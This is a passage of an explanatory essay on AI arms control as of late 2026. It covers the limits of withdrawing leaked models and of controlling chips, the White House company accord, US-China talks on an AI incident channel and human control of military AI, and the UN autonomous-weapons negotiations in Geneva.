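Running such a model is harder than storing it. It needs about a terabyte of fast memory, which usually means a server that has at least eight specialised chips and costs several hundred thousand dollars. A criminal group or a small state could afford one, but serving millions of people takes many thousands of chips. Controlling hardware can therefore limit how widely people use a leaked model, but it probably can't stop a determined group from using it.

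Withdrawing a model also has only a brief effect if others are close behind. Open models have generally trailed the best closed ones by a few months to a year. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, and Mahmood cites estimates that American companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If the gap is six months, withdrawing a closed model keeps its abilities out of general circulation for about six months, unless a limit also covers the companies catching up.

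The methods are harder to remove than the models. Researchers have published most of the basic ones, and engineers take the rest with them from job to job. Some of the engineers' skill is tacit, such as knowing why a huge training run has gone wrong. A long halt in training the largest models might erode that skill, as the pause in nuclear testing seems to have eroded bomb designers' judgement, but many people would still be training smaller ones.

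Hardware is the easiest part to give up, and it wears out on its own. A chip in constant use may last five to ten years, whereas half of any stock of uranium-235 will still exist in 700 million years. If the world stopped making advanced chips, its capacity to train large models would begin to shrink within a decade, though better methods would offset part of the loss. Restarting production would take years because the factories depend on specialised suppliers and workers, much as restarting production of the Stinger missile depended on a few retired employees. But stopping production would be enormously expensive, since phones, cars and hospitals need chips from many of the same factories.

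### What governments had agreed by the end of November 2026

The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September provides for internal safety controls, an oversight team and outside audits. According to Mahmood, its purpose is to reduce cyber, biological and chemical risks, but it does not regulate autonomous weapons or legally compel the companies to act. He suspects that it may give them an excuse to cut unprofitable spending. If so, it would be the kind of restraint Huntington distrusted, in which the parties give up something they no longer want. The audits could still be useful practice for the early, limited checking that Baker recommends.

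The United States and China announced their dialogue in late September, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

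EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Arms controllers call such steps confidence-building measures, which make accidents less likely to start a war but do not limit what anyone builds.

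After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". China's account was vaguer. Its state news agency said Xi had told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The restriction on AI acting alone in "major" actions would probably not cover a drone that kills one soldier, even if thousands of drones each did the same.

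Some American officials and advisers want to wait before bargaining over AI itself. Mahmood reports that they hope to extend America's lead over China to as much as two years, so that China would rather accept a deal than fall further behind. He argues that arms control has succeeded only between equals, or when the weaker side had concluded that it could not win. The Washington Naval Treaty is an example of the second case, since Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because it could not outbuild America. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. Waiting for China to give up hope could therefore take a long time, and both countries would keep building in the meantime.

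The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November without a binding agreement. They took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members each have a veto. Its members had agreed to ban blinding lasers but could not agree to ban landmines. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported such rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

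The members agreed to two more years of work by a group of government experts, who will draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained in CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year".

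The willing countries could leave the forum and write their own treaty, as Canada's allies did with landmines. A month before the conference, 163 states had supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations, so the treaty would have plenty of members. But the countries developing the most advanced autonomous weapons would probably stay out, and a member with a hostile neighbour might later regret joining, as Finland did with mines. A narrower ban, for example on machines that select people as targets, would restrict armies less. The Red Cross wants that ban along with limits on other autonomous weapons. Like the laser protocol, it would ban a purpose rather than a whole technology. But armies gave up blinding lasers before they relied on them, whereas Russia and Ukraine are already using drones that can attack on their own.
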